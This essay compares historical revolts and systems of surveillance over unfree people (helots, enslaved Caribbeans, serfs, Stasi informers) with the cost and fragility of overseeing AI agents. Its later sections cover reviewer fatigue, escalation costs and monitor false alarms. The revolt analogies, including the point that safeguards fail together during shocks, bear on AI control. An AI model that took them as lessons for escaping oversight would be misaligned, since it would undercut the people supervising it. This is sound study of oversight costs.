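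Revolts were more frequent in the Caribbean. Eighteenth-century Jamaica averaged about one violent outbreak every five years. Treaties in 1739 and 1740 ended a long war in the mountains and recognized the freedom of communities of escaped people, but slavery on the plantations continued for almost another century.

These counts contain errors in both directions. Mark notes that authorities sometimes suppressed news of a revolt, or called it something else, to avoid panic. They could also see plots that did not exist. Rumors of conspiracy spread fast and far among whites, especially after a real revolt elsewhere, according to Slavery and Remembrance's *Rebellions and Conspiracies*. In 1822 a court in Charleston hanged 35 men for planning a revolt under Denmark Vesey. Historians still disagree about how much of the plan was real, because frightened prisoners supplied most of the evidence. Lists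 of revolts also leave out the slow work, broken tools and short escapes that made up most resistance.

Even failed revolts could be expensive for the people who profited from slavery. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* reports an estimate by the historian David Richardson that resistance aboard slave ships kept about a million Africans from being shipped across the Atlantic. At least 11 million others were shipped. Captives seldom took over a ship, but the danger gave owners a reason to pay for larger crews and more weapons, which made every voyage more expensive.

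### The helots after an earthquake and a defeat

In about 464 BC an earthquake wrecked Sparta. Diodorus, a Greek historian writing four centuries later, put the dead at more than 20,000, which is probably too high. According to Plutarch, the king called the surviving citizens to arms at once, so helots who had gathered to attack the city found soldiers waiting. The revolt spread anyway in Messenia, a region Sparta had conquered west of the Taygetus mountains, and two towns of free subjects joined it. The rebels fortified Mount Ithome. According to the surviving text of Thucydides, they held it into a tenth year, though many scholars suspect a copying error and think the siege was shorter.

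Sparta could not take the mountain alone and asked its allies, including Athens, for help. The Spartans then came to fear that the Athenian troops would side with the rebels, and sent them home. The Athenians were insulted, ended the alliance, and made a new one with Argos, Sparta's old enemy. Sparta finally let the rebels leave with their families. Losing Athens as an ally may have been the most damaging result of the revolt for Sparta, and it would not appear in any account of what Sparta spent on guarding helots.

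The second failure followed Sparta's defeat at Leuctra in 371 BC, where a Theban army killed about 400 of the 700 Spartan citizens who fought. The Thebans invaded Sparta's territory in the winter of 370–369 BC. Kennell's *Agreste genus* describes a general revolt that included helots from Laconia, Sparta's home region, many of whom went over to the Theban army. So many others accepted a Spartan offer of freedom in return for fighting that the citizens became afraid of them.

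Sparta lost most of its helots and a third of its territory, including more than half its arable land, when Messenia became an independent state. The revolt in Laconia failed, and helots there went on farming for Spartans almost until the Romans took control. Kennell observes that the Laconian helots, unlike the Messenians, had no collective identity that set them apart from their masters. The Messenians also had a mountain range between them and Sparta and a Theban army to protect them, which may have mattered just as much.

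### Saint-Domingue

The French colony of Saint-Domingue produced about two-fifths of the world's sugar in 1791. History Today's *The British Army and the Slave Revolt* puts its population at half a million enslaved people, 30,000 whites and 30,000 free people of color. The historian David Geggus notes in *The British Occupation of Saint Domingue 1793-98* (1978) that the world's only successful slave revolt took place in a colony where earlier resistance had been comparatively slight. A planter judging by past revolts would have thought Jamaica more dangerous.

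The French Revolution divided the people who were supposed to keep order. White factions fought each other, the colonial administration collapsed, and free people of color took up arms to demand equal rights. In late August 1791, after the planning meeting of drivers, coachmen and other trusted workers, enslaved people on the northern plain rose up and burned the estates.

Even so, Geggus argues, the revolt was languishing by early 1793 and could have died out if France had not gone to war with Britain and Spain. The Spanish hired rebel fighters, including Toussaint Louverture. A French commissioner, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax, declared slavery abolished that summer as foreign invasion threatened. Toussaint changed sides in 1794 and fought for France. Rival governments were now competing for enslaved people's help, and the French needed that help enough to accept their freedom.

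British troops landed in September 1793 to take the colony and preserve slavery there. Geggus estimates in *Yellow Fever in the 1790s* (1979) that Britain sent 20,200 soldiers over five years and that about 12,700 died, some 95% of them from disease. Before the revolution, the French garrison had lost about 6% of its men in an average year, and under 3% by 1786. Most British regiments lost between half and three-quarters of their men. The newcomers had no immunity to yellow fever, and their commanders crowded them into ports full of mosquitoes. Soldiers rushed in during an emergency therefore died at a far higher rate than those in a peacetime garrison.

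The financial loss was also large. British officials in the colony paid out £5.77 million, and Geggus's estimates for soldiers' pay, equipment and transport bring the total to about £7 million. Taxes in the occupied zone and British duties on its trade raised roughly £645,000, less than a tenth of the total. But £7 million was under 5% of British military spending in those years, and Geggus finds that the campaigns in Europe were just as wasteful. Britain was also trying to acquire a rich colony, so not all of the spending went toward suppressing a revolt.

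The British recruited at least 7,000 enslaved men to replace the soldiers who died. The long war also trained their opponents. Toussaint had a few hundred men in July 1793 and at least 13,000 by 1798. Geggus writes in *The British Invasion* that the British government accepted by mid-1796 that it could not win, but stayed for two more years because it feared how a withdrawal would affect slaves in its own colonies.

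France tried to regain control of Saint-Domingue in 1802 and lost almost 25,000 of 35,000 men in nine months. Haiti declared independence on January 1, 1804. BnF's *The 1802 Expedition to Saint-Domingue (Haiti) and the Louisiana Purchase* records that France recognized the new state only in 1825, in exchange for a promise of 150 million francs. The money was meant to make Haitians who had won their freedom, and their children, compensate the former colonists for their losses.

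### A defeated revolt that helped end slavery

Jamaica's planters still had a loyal militia and a British garrison in 1831, but they were losing political support in London. British abolitionists had adopted full emancipation as their goal the year before, and news of the debate reached the estates. *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean Hasten the End of Slavery* (Gott, 2020) describes a widespread belief that the king had already granted freedom. Samuel Sharpe and others used religious meetings that had grown up around the mission churches, but that the missionaries did not run, to organize a strike across estates. The strike was planned to begin after the Christmas holiday, and it quickly became a rebellion.

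Militia and regular troops took several weeks to suppress the Jamaica rebellion. The Jamaica Gleaner (2015) puts the cost at £175,000 for military operations and about £1.15 million in other losses, so counting only military spending would leave out about 87% of the total. Estimates of the number of enslaved people killed range from about 500 (Ward 2022, *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*) to about 900 (Making Freedom, *Jamaica Rebellion*).

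The planters won, but slavery on the island lasted less than three more years. In May 1832, a week after Sharpe's execution, Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition, and passed the act in 1833. Most explanations of abolition emphasize either the abolitionists' campaign or the declining importance of Caribbean sugar. The political economist Gabriel Leon-Ablan argues in a draft paper, *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (2024), that revolts had a separate effect, because they made slaves less valuable to owners living in Britain.

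He compares 192 parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales by how many of their residents owned slaves in colonies with revolts. Members of Parliament from constituencies with more of these owners were more likely to support abolition, and he attributes between 37 and 43 votes to this effect. Records from Jamaica support his explanation. After a large revolt, the price of slaves and the value of exports fell, while the colony spent more on soldiers and police and took on more debt. Owners then had some reason to give up their slaves for compensation, which Parliament eventually set at £20 million, or about 5% of Britain's yearly output.

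The act passed its second reading unopposed, so although these figures show how revolts shifted support, they don't show that abolition would have failed without the revolts. They do suggest that a revolt can end a system of control without defeating its army, by persuading the people who profit from the system to give it up in return for payment.

### What the failures had in common

| Failure | What weakened control | How rebels coordinated | What followed |
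|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta, about 464 BC | Earthquake | Shared Messenian identity, mountain stronghold | Rebels left under a truce; Athens broke with Sparta |
| Sparta, after 371 BC | Defeat and invasion | Joined the invading army | Messenia became free; Laconia did not |
| Saint-Domingue, from 1791 | Divided rulers, then foreign war | Meetings of trusted workers, later whole armies | Independence |
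| Jamaica, 1831–32 | Political split with London | Religious meetings, holiday strike | Military defeat, then abolition |

Control failed when an outside shock or a split among the rulers came at a time when the unfree could act together. But it is easy to find a shock before almost any disaster, so cases that met only one of these two conditions are a better test. In Barbados in 1816, the rebels had an island-wide plan and experienced leaders, but the armed groups on the planters' side stayed united and broke the revolt within days. In 425 BC the Athenians fortified Pylos, on the Messenian coast, and encouraged helots to desert. Some did, but no general revolt followed. These cases fit the pattern but are too few to prove it.

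The two conditions are also connected. An invading army weakens the guards and offers rebels a place to go, and a quarrel among rulers gives rebels an opportunity and possible allies. A single event can disable several safeguards at once, so it is risky to assume that they will fail separately.

### Why quiet years understate the cost

Take an invented colony that would lose £5 million in a general revolt. In an ordinary year, the chance of one is 0.5%. One year in ten brings a shock such as an invasion, and the chance in that year is 15.5%. Then:

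expected yearly loss = £5 million × (0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 15.5%) = £100,000

If shocks arrive at random, the colony still has about a 55% chance of going thirty years without a revolt. An official who correctly calculated the risk for ordinary years alone would estimate the expected loss at £25,000, a quarter of the true figure.

More than three-quarters of the expected loss comes from the shock years. Halving the danger in those years would save an average of £38,750 a year, while removing all the danger in ordinary years would save only £22,500. The colony should therefore care most about how its guards would perform during an invasion, but that is where it has the least experience. An AI company has a similar gap if all its evidence of its agents' good behavior comes from periods when its monitoring systems were working normally.

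### Unrest after Russia freed the serfs

Rulers who understood this danger sometimes loosened control to reduce it. In 1856 Tsar Alexander II warned Moscow's nobles that the serfs might free themselves if the government did not free them first. He freed the serfs in 1861, partly to prevent a revolt, but unrest rose sharply.

Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, measured the increase using a chronicle of peasant disturbances that Soviet historians compiled from archives. It lists 3,775 events from 1851 to 1871, including refusals to work or pay, thefts, attacks and formal complaints. Coverage is uneven because officials inspected some provinces more than others, and because the interior ministry reported to the tsar more often from 1858. Soviet historians also had a political reason to look hard for unrest before the reform.

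To deal with these problems, Finkel and colleagues compared serfs with peasants who lived on land belonging to the state or the royal family. These peasants made up slightly less than half of the total, and the 1861 reform did not directly affect them. Better reporting or a bad harvest should have raised the count for both groups. If unrest rose only among the former serfs, the reform was probably the cause.

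Refusals by former serfs in 1861 and 1862 ran 720% above their average for the previous decade, or about eight more per province each year. Theft and violence roughly quadrupled. Neither rose among the other peasants. Compared with only the three years before the reform, when the ministry was already reporting more often, refusals by former serfs still rose by about 267%. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order.

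Finkel and colleagues attribute the unrest to disappointment with the reform. It had not made rebellion noticeably easier, since peasants still could not move freely and the army remained loyal. Serfs became legally free at once, but they had to pay for land they considered their own. The government had too few officials and surveyors to divide the estates itself, so it let landlords draw up the charters that set each village's land and payments. Many landlords kept the best fields. At the start of 1863, peasants had not signed about half of the 73,195 charters in force. Of the 387 disturbances over liberation, 350 were about its terms, and such disturbances were most common where the soil was fertile and there was more to lose.

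Many peasants also believed that the tsar had intended something better and that nobles were hiding it. Enslaved people in Jamaica had believed much the same about their king and the planters. In *The Tocqueville Paradox*, Finkel and Gehlbach build a model in which people treat a promised reform as a contract and become more likely to rebel when local officials deliver less. In the model, a more ambitious promise leads officials to deliver more, but it also raises people's expectations, which makes rebellion more likely.

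The increase was brief. After 1862, refusals by former serfs fell to 21% below their pre-reform level, partly because the charters were finished and partly because troops had punished resistance. The disturbances that still occurred tended to be larger. The harvest gains that Markevich and Zhuravskaya found continued, so the unrest is a better argument against letting landlords decide how much freedom their former serfs would get than for keeping serfdom.

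## What did guarding do to the guarding society's own institutions?

Most Spartan citizens never fought a helot revolt, and most white Southerners never saw a slave rebellion, but preparing for one could still affect how they raised their children, what they could read and who could speak in public. These effects are hard to measure because nobody accounted for them separately, and because a society can have harsh institutions for reasons unrelated to its unfree workers. Sparta is the most famous example, and historians still disagree about how much of its way of life came from fear of the helots.

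### Helots and citizens

Helots farmed the citizens' land in Laconia and Messenia and handed over part of the crop. The citizens lived in Sparta and did not work in trades or on farms. The state took boys from their families at about seven for a shared upbringing meant to make them tough and obedient. As adults they ate every evening with a mess group. Each man had to contribute barley flour, wine, cheese and figs to his mess every month, and he lost his citizenship if he could not.

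Nobody counted the helots, so Scheidel estimates in *Helot Numbers* how many the land could have fed in the early fifth century BC. He starts with 115,000 to 145,000 hectares of farmland, half of it fallow each year, yielding 650 to 900 kilograms of barley per hectare. He subtracts seed, spoilage and what about 30,000 Spartans, including families, would have used, then divides the rest by what a helot needed in a year. This gives 69,000 to 219,000 helots, or between two and seven for every Spartan. These are probably maximums, since some land went unused and Spartans traded some grain away.

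Herodotus wrote that seven helots went with each of the 5,000 Spartans who fought the Persians at Plataea in 479 BC. Scheidel thinks this was possible only if harvests were very good and everyone ate very little. He suspects that Herodotus was not reporting an actual count.

### How Spartans protected themselves

The best evidence that Spartans feared the helots is their 421 BC treaty of alliance with Athens, in which Athens promised to help if the slave population revolted. Cartledge (2024), in *Sparta*, stresses that the Spartans put this clause in a text that both cities displayed at major sanctuaries, where anyone could read about Sparta's weakness.

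Three years earlier, Sparta had sent 700 helots to fight in northern Greece under the general Brasidas. Thucydides writes in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1919 translation) that the Spartans were glad to have them gone. He adds that the Spartans had once invited the helots who had served best in war to come forward and be freed. About 2,000 put on crowns and toured the temples. The Spartans then secretly killed them, reasoning that the first to claim freedom would also be the first to rebel.

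If the killings Thucydides describes happened, they gave helots a strong reason to hide their abilities. But Thucydides was an Athenian describing an enemy, he gives no date, and he admits that nobody knew how each man died. Historians disagree about whether to believe him. Several thousand helots answered later Spartan calls for recruits, which is hard to explain if they remembered that earlier volunteers had been killed.

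Aristotle reported that the ephors, Sparta's five yearly magistrates, declared war on the helots whenever they took office, so that killing one would not bring religious pollution. His account of Sparta is lost, and the report survives because Plutarch cited it more than four centuries later. Isocrates gives it some support, writing in about 340 BC that the ephors could execute helots without trial, though he was attacking Sparta at the time. Cartledge accepts the declaration of war and thinks it may be unique in history. He also points out that Aristotle wrote well after Messenia became free, when the Spartans may have changed how they treated their remaining helots. The declaration may therefore have been a late practice.

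The evidence for the krypteia is weaker still. Plato, who gives the earliest description, says young men went barefoot in winter, slept without bedding and wandered the country day and night without servants. He mentions no killing. But Plutarch says magistrates sent out the most sensible young men with daggers, and that they hid by day, killed helots they caught on the roads at night, and sometimes killed the strongest helots in the fields. The only other source for the killings is a short summary by Heraclides Lembos, from the second century BC.

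Many scholars assumed that Plutarch and Heraclides both took the story of the krypteia from Aristotle. Psoma (2024), in *The Spartan Krypteia Revisited*, argues that Plutarch took it from Heraclides, who was careless and liked stories of atrocities. Heraclides's summaries confuse two Athenian politicians, and they include a ruler who threw prostitutes into the sea and another who burned men alive in a bronze bull. Aristotle's surviving *Politics* discusses the helots but doesn't mention the krypteia. Neither does Xenophon, who knew Sparta well and recorded how much the helots hated their masters. Psoma concludes that the krypteia was survival training for a military unit of the same name, which fought in a battle in 222 BC.

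Rees, in *Was the Krypteia Sparta's Secret Police?*, reviews the same texts and rates the popular claim false. "Unproven" might be fairer. Heraclides' taste for cruelty makes him a poor witness, but it doesn't show that he invented this story. Plato's speaker is a Spartan praising his city's training, so he would be unlikely to mention murder.

### Did fear of the helots make Sparta what it was?

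Livius, a website on ancient history, repeats the traditional view that holding the Messenians forced the Spartans to become a military class that was always on guard. Cartledge defends a version of this view, arguing that the helots were a subject people held by the whole community rather than a collection of private slaves. Only the state could free them, and its officials declared war on them as a group. The danger they posed therefore concerned the whole state, unlike the danger from a few runaways on an Athenian farm.

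A review of *Helots and Their Masters in Laconia and Messenia* (2005) lists Roobaert, Talbert and Whitby among those who doubt that Spartan fear, or the brutality it caused, was so extreme. Brewminate's *Spartan Krypteia* quotes Talbert's view that the krypteia was meant much more to "blood" young Spartans than to keep the helots down. On this view, young men did kill helots, but as part of their education.

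The case that guarding the helots shaped Sparta's own institutions depends heavily on one sentence in Thucydides. In the 1919 translation, he writes that most Spartan measures had always been adopted "with a view to guarding against the Helots", but the Greek can also mean that most of Sparta's dealings with the helots were about guarding against them. The first reading implies that a well-informed contemporary thought fear explained Spartan institutions in general, while the second implies that he thought it explained Spartan policy toward the helots, which few people would dispute.

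Other Greek states offer a rough test of whether fear of serfs was the main cause of Sparta's institutions. Van Wees argues in *Conquerors and Serfs* that many of them, including Thessaly and the cities of Crete, also conquered their neighbors and made them serfs. Aristotle reports that Thessaly's serfs often revolted, yet the Thessalian nobles never built anything like the Spartan upbringing. Cretan cities did have common messes and military training, though Aristotle says their serfs stayed quiet. This is the opposite of what we would expect if such institutions came mainly from fear of serfs. Aristotle's remarks are brief and cover only two regions, but they suggest that Sparta's way of life also had other causes, such as wars with neighboring cities.

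### How closely did Spartans watch the helots?

Hodkinson's *Spartiates, Helots and the Direction of the Agrarian Economy* asks how far Spartans directed farm work and compares them with masters in Russia, the American South and precolonial Africa. Masters there generally interfered most when they lived nearby and demanded labor, and least when they collected dues from a distance. Russian nobles who lived on their estates almost always demanded labor. Nobles away in Moscow or the army often settled for dues because they doubted that their stewards could supervise the work.

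Helots paid in produce, probably as a share of the harvest, so an owner gained from a better harvest and had some reason to interfere. Owners near Sparta could do so easily because they could walk to their fields. Archaeologists found few storage jars at the farms closest to the city, which suggests that owners took the crop home. Messenian estates, 40 to 70 kilometers away, were too far for regular visits by citizens who had to be back in Sparta for dinner. Most helots in one well-studied part of western Messenia seem to have lived in a single village of more than a thousand people. Hodkinson thinks that owners there relied on leading helots, whom an ancient dictionary calls *mnôionomoi*. These men could have gained from the arrangement and helped keep order.

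If Hodkinson is right, many Messenian helots rarely saw a Spartan, so constant terror probably does not explain their obedience. But light supervision does not show that Spartans felt safe, because a village that runs its own affairs is also a good place to organize a revolt. Much of his case rests on analogy, which can show that an arrangement was workable but not that Spartans used it.

### Armies abroad and a shrinking citizen body

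Historians have often argued that fear of the helots made Sparta reluctant to send its army far away. Brasidas took helots and hired soldiers north, but no citizen army. In 396 BC King Agesilaus went to fight the Persians in Asia with only 30 Spartan citizens, along with 2,000 freed helots and 6,000 allies. Yet the 5,000 Spartans at Plataea in 479 BC were at least 70% of all citizens between 20 and 50, by Scheidel's estimates. Any fear of the helots did not stop Sparta from sending most of its soldiers away that year, although taking many helots along would have made home safer.

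Between Plataea and Agesilaus's expedition, Sparta faced a helot revolt in the 460s and lost most of its citizens. It had 8,000 to 9,000 adult male citizens in the early fifth century BC, but Aristotle later put the number below a thousand and said the shortage of men had destroyed the city. A state with so few citizens would have hesitated to risk them abroad even if its helots had been content.

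The loss of citizens probably had more to do with property than with helots. Inheritance and marriage gathered land into fewer hands, and men who could no longer contribute their share to the common mess lost full citizenship. According to Kennell, as few as a hundred men may have owned the land by the middle of the third century BC. Sparta could have replaced the lost citizens by granting full citizenship to poorer Spartans and freed helots. It used both groups as soldiers but denied most of them that status.

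By keeping its privileges for a few, Sparta ended up with fewer guards and made enemies among free people too. In about 398 BC Cinadon, who was not a full citizen, planned a coup. Xenophon writes that he took a possible recruit to the estates near Sparta and on each one pointed out a single enemy, the master, and many allies. Cinadon reportedly claimed that helots, freed helots and poorer Spartans would all gladly eat the citizens raw. Xenophon's account comes from an informer's story, but he was a contemporary and an admirer of Sparta, so he had little reason to invent this.

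### Laws against literacy and movement in the American South

Lawmakers in the American South wrote down what they feared, so the link between guarding and institutions is clearer there. In 1740, the year after a revolt at the Stono River, South Carolina made it a crime to teach enslaved people to write. Several states passed new laws against teaching in the early 1830s, as antislavery pamphlets reached the South and Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia. North Carolina's legislators wrote in the preamble to their 1830 law that reading and writing made enslaved people dissatisfied and led to rebellion. The law still allowed enslaved people to be taught arithmetic, presumably because owners wanted workers who could count.

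Owners worried about enslaved people learning to write partly because written passes controlled their movement. In 1836 Frederick Douglass, then enslaved in Maryland, forged passes for himself and several friends before an attempted escape. People who were illiterate could not forge passes, but they also could not keep accounts or follow written orders. Some owners ignored the literacy bans because a literate worker was more useful to them. Historians commonly estimate that 5 to 10% of enslaved people could read. As with manumission, an owner could profit while his neighbors shared the risk. An AI developer, like an owner who kept workers illiterate, gives up some usefulness for control when it denies an agent information that would make the agent both more useful and harder to control.

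Limits on movement also made workers less useful. Many states barred enslaved people from hiring out their own time, an arrangement in which a craftsman found his own customers and paid his owner a fixed sum. The arrangement suited skilled work because the owner did not need to supervise, so owners in towns often broke the law. Bans on manumission similarly harmed skilled work.

Other laws restricted free people. After the trials over Denmark Vesey's alleged plot in 1822, South Carolina began jailing free Black sailors while their ships were in port and made the captains pay for the sailors' keep. A Supreme Court justice called the law unconstitutional the next year, but the state kept it. Shipowners who had nothing to do with slavery lost these crew members whenever their ships called at Charleston.

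### Censoring the mail and silencing Congress

In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed large numbers of pamphlets to white Southerners, including ministers and politicians. A group of men in Charleston broke into the post office and took the pamphlets, and a crowd burned them the next night. Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, said he had no legal power to ban such mail but would not make local postmasters deliver it. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for a ban. Congress refused, and in 1836 it prohibited postmasters from withholding mail. Southern postmasters continued to withhold mail under state laws until the Civil War.

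The House of Representatives went further in limiting its own debates. Under the gag rule of May 1836, it set aside all petitions about slavery without printing or discussing them. In 1840 it stopped receiving them. Former president John Quincy Adams, by then a congressman, fought the rule until the House dropped it in December 1844, by 108 votes to 80. The rule probably hurt slavery's defenders. It let abolitionists argue that slavery threatened white people's rights as well, and they sent far more petitions.

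Fear of revolt was only part of the reason for this censorship. Slaveholders said that antislavery arguments would reach the enslaved and provoke an uprising, but they were also protecting valuable property and their power in Washington. They also worried about white voters who owned no slaves. In 1857 Hinton Helper, a white North Carolinian, used census figures to argue that slavery kept non-slaveholding whites poor. Some of his figures were unreliable, and he was openly hostile to Black people. Southern authorities treated his book as a danger, and in 1860 a North Carolina court convicted Daniel Worth, a minister, of circulating it. Men who had to ride in slave patrols could not safely debate in public whether slavery was worth the burden it placed on them.

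### Watching people who could not leave

East Germany was not a slave society, since its people worked for wages and could change jobs, but hardly any of them could leave after the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, watched them. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. That was roughly 0.6 staff members and just over one informer per hundred people, not counting border troops or ordinary police. The paid staff were a smaller share of the population than Jamaica's garrison had been.

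*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) studies how Stasi surveillance affected people after Germany reunified in 1990. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state or each other, so the study compares places on either side of internal administrative borders. People there lived in much the same conditions, but under different Stasi offices, some of which recruited more informers than others. The study combines this comparison with an instrumental-variable method, which uses only the differences in informer numbers that came from how the Stasi organized itself.

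The effects outlasted the Stasi. Where there had been more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less, earned less, and were more often unemployed and less likely to work for themselves. *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), an early version, also found fewer patents per person and larger population losses through the 1990s and 2000s. The 2016 version adds that people in these places took part in fewer social activities. A plausible explanation is that people who had learned to be careful about what they said kept avoiding activities that depend on trusting others, such as starting a business.

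These results compare districts with more surveillance to districts with less, so they do not measure the cost of the whole system. A district that recruited many informers may also have been stricter in other ways, for example about who could go to university. Lichter and colleagues tested other explanations and concluded that surveillance was responsible. Some of the distrust may also have developed after surveillance ended, starting in 1992, when Germans could first read their own files and many discovered that a friend or colleague had informed on them. That distrust would still be a cost of surveillance.

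### False reports and guards who need a threat

Informers can also mislead the people they report to. If 100 people in a town of 100,000 are planning to flee, and informers report 80% of them and wrongly report only 2% of everyone else, the police receive 80 correct reports and about 2,000 false ones. More than 96% of the people they investigate had no plan to flee, and the investigation gives some of them a reason to dislike the government. Others learn to say only what is safe, so officials hear less about ordinary problems such as shortages.

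Bad news can reach rulers even when people fear them. In 1989 the Stasi told East Germany's leaders that the public was increasingly unhappy, but the leaders did little about it.

The people who judge how serious a threat is may also gain from it. The Stasi had roughly 20,000 staff when the Wall went up and more than four times as many in 1989, although the Wall had ended mass flight. Officials who wanted bigger departments had reason to keep finding enemies. But East Germany also had more Western visitors from the 1970s on, which gave the Stasi more people to watch. We can't tell which explanation matters more from the number of suspects it found, because a larger staff would have found more suspects either way. A company would have the same difficulty if it judged the danger from its AI agents by how many alerts its monitoring team raised.

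## What does it cost to oversee AI agents today?

A company that runs AI agents gets a bill for the computing they use, but its oversight costs are not collected in a single bill. It pays staff to review what the agents produce and pays for more computing to run automated monitors. Work is also delayed while someone approves it, and some jobs are never given to an agent because nobody could check the result. No public figure for the total seems to exist for any large company.

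Researchers have not settled on a way to measure it either. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, point out that agents reduce the effort of carrying out a task, while people still have to specify it and verify the outcome. They propose this score:

score = net value of the agent's work − weight × human oversight burden

The net value excludes computing costs and cannot exceed 1. The burden covers supervision time, interruptions, hard decisions and the strain of being accountable, compared with people doing the task without an agent. An agent that needs enough supervision gets a negative score even if its work is excellent. But the result depends largely on the choice of weight.

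### What reviewers do

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Almost all of the developers used agents several times a week. The researchers all worked at Microsoft, and so did twelve of the developers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to talk. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after an agent's work.

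Much of the effort came before the agent started the task. Developers wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete. They then worked out a plan with the agent and broke it into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it ran.

The developers talked most about reviewing finished work. One read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Review was slow partly because developers understood code less well when they had not written it. One spent a long time on a change as small as a font size. Developers also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had altered something else. As an invented example, suppose an agent writes a change in 5 minutes and a developer reviews it in 30. If the change then needs two rounds of corrections,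 each taking as long as the first pass, the agent spends 15 minutes in total and the developer spends 90.

Many developers took shortcuts, either treating passing tests as proof that the code was right or assuming that the agent had followed its plan. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing lines that "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure hours or money. Their participants gave agents fairly small tasks, while agents now often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Chen and Stratton provide better evidence of how much oversight agents need, since they found that agents made code reviews longer at 718 firms. In both studies, reviewers were mostly looking for honest mistakes. Little of their time counts as guarding, because a company would need most of this review even if it were certain that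 its agents meant well.

### Do reviewers get worse at reviewing?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. People also do less of the underlying work and lose the skill they need to judge it. When a rare and serious error comes up, the reviewer is tired and out of practice. Developers may make this worse if they train agents on those approvals, because the training rewards work that is easy to approve, such as a confident summary, whether or not it is right.

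Most remedies that Mitchell and colleagues suggest take staff time. Companies could require breaks, rotate reviewers, divide long tasks among several people, and have everyone regularly work without AI. They could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer spends one day in five working without AI, each hour of checking costs 25% more in salary, though the work done on that day also has some value.

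Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a long plan already under way. Better explanations from the agent might help, but they can be wrong, and they do not eliminate fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also say nobody has yet shown that well-aligned agents will not need oversight.

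Their paper is an argument and reports no new measurements. Some of its evidence is indirect, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The paper also relies on the developer interviews, which Passi helped analyze, so the two papers are not independent evidence. People plausibly tire of approving things, but one-time interviews cannot show that they lose skill. Showing a lasting loss would take studies that follow the same reviewers for months or years.

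If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a company's payroll understates the cost of overseeing AI agents. A tired reviewer earns the same salary but finds fewer problems, and if each check finds half as many, the company has to check twice as often.

### The price of asking a person

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the cost of a task in which an agent takes most steps alone and sends some to a person:

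cost per task = (automated step × all steps) + (human step − automated step) × steps sent to a person

Here "automated step" and "human step" are the costs of one step of each kind. The formula subtracts the cost of an automated step because the person's step replaces the agent's.

As an invented example, suppose a task has 100 steps, an automated step costs $0.02, and a human check costs $4. The last column assumes each step has the same independent chance of going to a person.

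| Steps sent to a person | All steps at the automated price | Extra cost of human checks | Total | Share spent on oversight | Tasks that stop at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.00 | $7.96 | $9.96 | 80% | 87% |
| 0.5% | $2.00 | $1.99 | $3.99 | 50% | 39% |
| 0.2% | $2.00 | $0.80 | $2.80 | 28% | 18% |

Once the agent sends more than about one step in 200 to a person, oversight costs more than the agent's own work. Cheaper computing does little to lower the total cost. If the price of an automated step fell by half, the total with 2% of steps sent to a person would drop only to $8.98, and 89% of that would be oversight.

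Sending fewer steps to people can also cost more than it saves, so Pal and Bhattacharya add a penalty for each mistake the agent makes alone. Cutting the share of steps sent to people from 2% to 0.2% saves $7.16 per task. If the missing checks would have caught one mistake per hundred tasks, the saving is worthwhile only when such a mistake costs less than $716.

They tested their approach on a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases from order to payment. They built a simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and ran it on the rest. At each point, it chose the step that had most often come next in the past. If it had too few examples, the next step was too unpredictable, or too much money was at stake, it asked a person instead.

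The agent asked a person for help between 1.90 and 3.02 times per case, depending on how much unpredictability Pal and Bhattacharya allowed, and cases averaged about 6.5 recorded events. With the most help, 55.6% of cases contained no wrong step, compared with 45.2% with the least. These figures depend on the person always choosing correctly, but reviewers who skim or tire will sometimes choose wrongly.

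A modern agent would probably need less help than the simulated one, which only copied common patterns. The test also counted a step as wrong whenever it differed from what the company had done, even if it would have worked. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often today's agents need a person, but they show how a few interruptions can affect most of a company's work. At one setting, 72.2% of steps in the full records were safe enough to leave to the agent by the study's rules, but only 49.6% of cases could run from start to finish without a person. Just 33 common situations, mostly around creating orders and recording goods and invoices, accounted for 13.4% of decisions in the test but came up in 69.1% of cases. A company that made a few such steps easy to check could free a large share of its work from interruptions.

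### Delay

The formula leaves out delay, because a check costs $4 whether the person does it at once or the next morning. Suppose the agent in the example needs ten minutes for its 100 steps, and each check takes an hour to come back. If 2% of steps are checked, the average task includes two hours of waiting, twelve times the agent's working time. The delay matters little if the company has other work for its agents and nobody needs the result soon. It matters much more if the task is repairing a website that customers cannot use.

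AI developers have also delayed their own models to improve safety. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior, after a series of incidents with misaligned agents. There seems to be no public estimate of what this cost them. For a company competing to release the best model, a delay of a few weeks could cost more than its whole monitoring budget.

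### Automated monitors

Software can read far more than people can, and it costs little per step. A monitor that costs a tenth as much as the agent it watches adds $0.20 to the $2.00 of computing in the example, and it pays for itself if it saves one human check in every twenty tasks. But if it wrongly flags 1% of steps and a person reviews each flag, the false alarms cost $3.98 per task, about twenty times as much as running the monitor, so the price of computing may matter much less than how often the monitor is wrong.

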